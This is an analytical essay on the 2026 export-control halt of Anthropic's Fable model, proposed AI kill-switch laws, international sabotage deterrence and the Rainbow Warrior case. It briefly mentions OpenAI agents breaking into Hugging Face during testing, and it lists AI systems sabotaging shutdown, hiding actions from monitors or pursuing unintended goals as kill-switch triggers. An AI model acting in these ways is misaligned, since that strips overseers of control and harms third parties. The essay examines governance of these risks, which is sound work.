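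Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, though the ban applied to all foreign nationals. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

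Both powers concern exports, and Anthropic probably doesn't export anything when a foreigner uses Fable. Giving a foreigner the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would probably count as an export. But a user only sends a question and receives an answer, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that a rival can extract some of the technology by training its own model on a great many answers. The export rules give that reply little support. They let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners inside the United States, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

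Rozenshtein thought the department had a plausible legal basis, because answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves be controlled technology. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department, but it had little prospect of a quick hearing before anyone else. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that usually governs judicial review of agency decisions. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they had poor evidence.

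On 23 June a customer, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether using a model is an export.

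The government partly lifted the ban on 26 June, letting Anthropic restore Mythos to selected American organisations, about 100 by Maldonado's count. On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

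Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments. The government thus gained a say in Anthropic's future releases without a vote in Congress. Maldonado complains that the settlement set no public standard for imposing or ending another shutdown.

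### Whether the state did better than a private actor

In the same week, Microsoft had to persuade a judge before it could act against the people behind the Amadey malware. Commerce didn't need a judge's approval, its letter became public only through a leak, and it could keep the ban in place for as long as it chose. A private company pursuing suspected criminals therefore faced more outside checks than the government did in shutting down a product that a lawful company had openly released.

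It is less clear whether the government was impartial. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as further proof that he had been right to exclude the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This gives some reason to suspect bias, but Commerce made the decision, and Hegseth's pleasure at it doesn't show that he influenced it. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. That suggests a wider concern about hacking, although OpenAI received a request before its model's release and Anthropic received an order three days after its own. Bias would have been easier to confirm or rule out if Commerce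 had published a standard and applied it to every company.

The order also probably failed the necessity test. Maldonado thinks officials should have followed the usual practice for software flaws, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it a fixed time to fix it. If the fix had failed, the government could have demanded a block on one kind of request or limited the model to vetted users. The government accepted a similar arrangement for Mythos two weeks later. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused to fix the problem, the government had fewer options, but it could still have ordered the company to block the technique. And if other public models could do the same things, switching Fable off gave little protection, because an attacker could use one of them instead.

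Amazon behaved much as Alder should. It found what it thought was a danger in another company's product, and the matter went to the government. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, so it could have interfered to some extent on its own, and its investment in the company gave it a reason not to exaggerate the problem. But the outcome shows that alerting the authorities can do harm. In Alder's calculation, appealing to the regulator caused no deaths. If the regulator responded by ordering every water plant to turn off Birch's software that night, the same 20 people could die as in Alder's own halt. Alder should therefore ask for the narrowest order that would work, and tell the regulator what would happen to plants that lost the software.

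The government still had some advantages over a private actor. Everyone knew who had given the order, so Anthropic knew whom to negotiate with. Commerce's AI testing centre could examine the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says its researchers agreed both were extremely strong. Voters could also punish the government at an election, but an election covers hundreds of issues and offers little help to a hospital that has just lost access to Fable.

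### The AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. Several members of Congress have since proposed such processes. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

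Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would require developers to be able to shut down or restrict their own systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency, but the bill wouldn't let officials shut a system down themselves. Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials might start by ordering the developer to disable one capability or limit who could use the system.

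The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and that bring in at least $500 million a year from outside users. The Secretary could act if a system sabotaged an order to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended. The Secretary could also act if an AI system's unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage.

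A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Secretary would have to answer within five days, and the company would have 60 days to go to court. A company could expect a formal answer within about a week, whereas Anthropic's negotiations took two and a half weeks. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* notes that the order would stay in force in the meantime. This is sensible if an AI system is out of control, but a mistaken order could do most of its damage before a judge saw it. Under Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary would also have to report every order to Congress and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying one.

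The bill would have done little about either of the summer's main incidents. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such testing. Its triggers mostly concern systems that escape control, so it probably wouldn't cover a jailbreak, in which a person misuses a system that is otherwise working normally. In a case like Fable's, Commerce could still use export letters unless Congress also restricted them.

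Other bills divide the power differently. The Frontier Act, introduced the same month, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also license independent organisations to assess AI companies. War on the Rocks argues that both parts are needed, because assessors can't stop anything without legal power, and an official who lacks a good assessor may stop the wrong thing. Senator John Kennedy's bill would require a kill switch but let each company decide when to use its own. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to speed Kennedy's bill through the Senate in September, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that checks prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’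 bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then improve, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts those majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

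### When states halt each other

Kill switch laws work only inside a country's borders. Locke observed that independent rulers relate to one another as people do without a state. They have no common judge, so each decides its own disputes. A state that halts an AI project abroad, though it has an army, is therefore otherwise in much the same position as Alder.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that states will do this anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI, its rivals would feel threatened and sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage would deter every state from trying. The paper recommends that states make the steps of escalation clear to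 one another and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer bystanders.

Deterrence might prevent a reckless race without any attack. But each state would decide for itself when a rival's project had become too dangerous, and it would also gain from setting that rival back. Because several states could act alone, the unilateralist's curse would make sabotage too frequent, and Hendrycks and his co-authors set no procedure to correct for this. A state wouldn't have to publish its reasons, let anyone else review its evidence or compensate bystanders if its sabotage also disabled a hospital's computers.

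MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published a draft treaty with more safeguards in 2025. Member states would agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. If they had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build it anyway, they could take "Protective Actions", ranging from sabotage to military strikes. These would have to be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, states would have to try gentler measures such as sanctions first. The acting state would have to say publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop, and it would have to stop once the threat had ended. A council of member states would review whether the action had been necessary and proportionate.

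Commerce met few of these conditions in June. It did not publish its reasons or the terms for restoring access, and no outside body reviewed the order after it ended. A public statement would have been especially useful because other developers could have checked their own models for the same weakness.

The treaty's main problem is that it would also allow action against countries that never signed it. A treaty can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't agreed to it, and the United Nations Charter overrides other treaties. The Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's permission. A data centre isn't an armed attack, so the members would have to argue that superintelligence threatens every country so severely that stopping it counts as self-defence. A government that thought superintelligence was safe, or a long way off, would reject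 that argument and might retaliate. The council's review would come after the action and couldn't undo any deaths, though the prospect of it might make a government more careful.

### The sinking of the Rainbow Warrior

An elected government can also give proper orders for something the state has no right to do. On 10 July 1985, French intelligence agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship moored in Auckland, New Zealand. Greenpeace had planned to sail it to Moruroa atoll to protest against French nuclear tests. Fernando Pereira, a photographer on board, drowned.

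The French government's authority to act did not extend to Auckland. The bombing failed the necessity test, because the ship threatened nobody and the French navy could have kept it out of French waters when it arrived at the atoll. France was also defending its own weapons programme against critics who were themselves trying to halt a dangerous technology.

France at first denied responsibility. But New Zealand's police had caught two of the agents, who pleaded guilty to manslaughter and received ten-year sentences. In September the French defence minister resigned and the prime minister admitted that French agents had sunk the ship. The following year the UN Secretary-General ruled that France must apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million, and that the two agents should spend three years on a French military base in the Pacific. France brought both home early. Arbitrators later awarded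 Greenpeace about $8 million.

Greenpeace did better than the owners of the buildings that the alcalde destroyed in San Francisco, who got nothing from the city. This was largely because another state's police could investigate and its government could take the dispute to the United Nations. If the agents had sunk the ship in a French port, the police would have answered to the ministers who ordered the bombing.

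### State and private action compared

The June order can be compared with what private actors do when they halt something without permission, as Alder did, or go to court first, as Microsoft did.

| | Private actor alone | Private actor with a court order | Commerce Department, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | None | The court's order | An export law of doubtful reach |
| Information | Its own tests | Its own evidence, given under oath | Amazon's report and the government's own experts |
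| Conflict of interest | Often a competitor | Often protecting its own business | Another department was in a dispute with the target |
| Prior approval | None | A judge | None outside the executive |
| Notice | None | A judge can waive it | None before the order took effect |
| Appeal | The target can sue | A hearing, usually within weeks | Negotiation, or a difficult lawsuit |
| Compensation | A court can order it | A bond may cover the parties | None in the published terms |
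| Punishment for error | Prosecution and damages | Loss of the order, and sometimes penalties | Mostly political |

The state's clearest advantage is its mandate, and even that was doubtful in June. It can also get better information because it can compel companies to hand over evidence, which a private actor usually can't do without a lawsuit. Commerce seems to have made little use of this power before it acted. The AI Kill Switch Act would help by requiring companies to report serious incidents within 15 days.

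The private actor with a court order does best on prior approval. The government can also get a judge's approval first, as American police already must for most searches of a home. A judge could hear an AI company at short notice, as a court did with No-IP within days of Microsoft's seizure, though in Anthropic's case the hearing should come before the shutdown unless the danger is immediate. Even the August 2026 memorandum on hacking foreign criminals requires two officials to approve each operation in writing, although both work for the executive.

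Private actors face much heavier punishment for a mistake than officials do. If Alder's halt killed 20 people, its managers could go to prison and lawsuits from its victims could bankrupt it. American officials who make the same mistake in good faith are usually immune from paying damages, and the government often doesn't have to pay either. Without this protection, officials might hesitate in a real emergency for fear of ruin. But fear of punishment is also one of the few things that stop private actors from intervening too often. Officials who don't share that fear need some other restraint, and a judge who can refuse them permission beforehand would be a better one than an election two years later.
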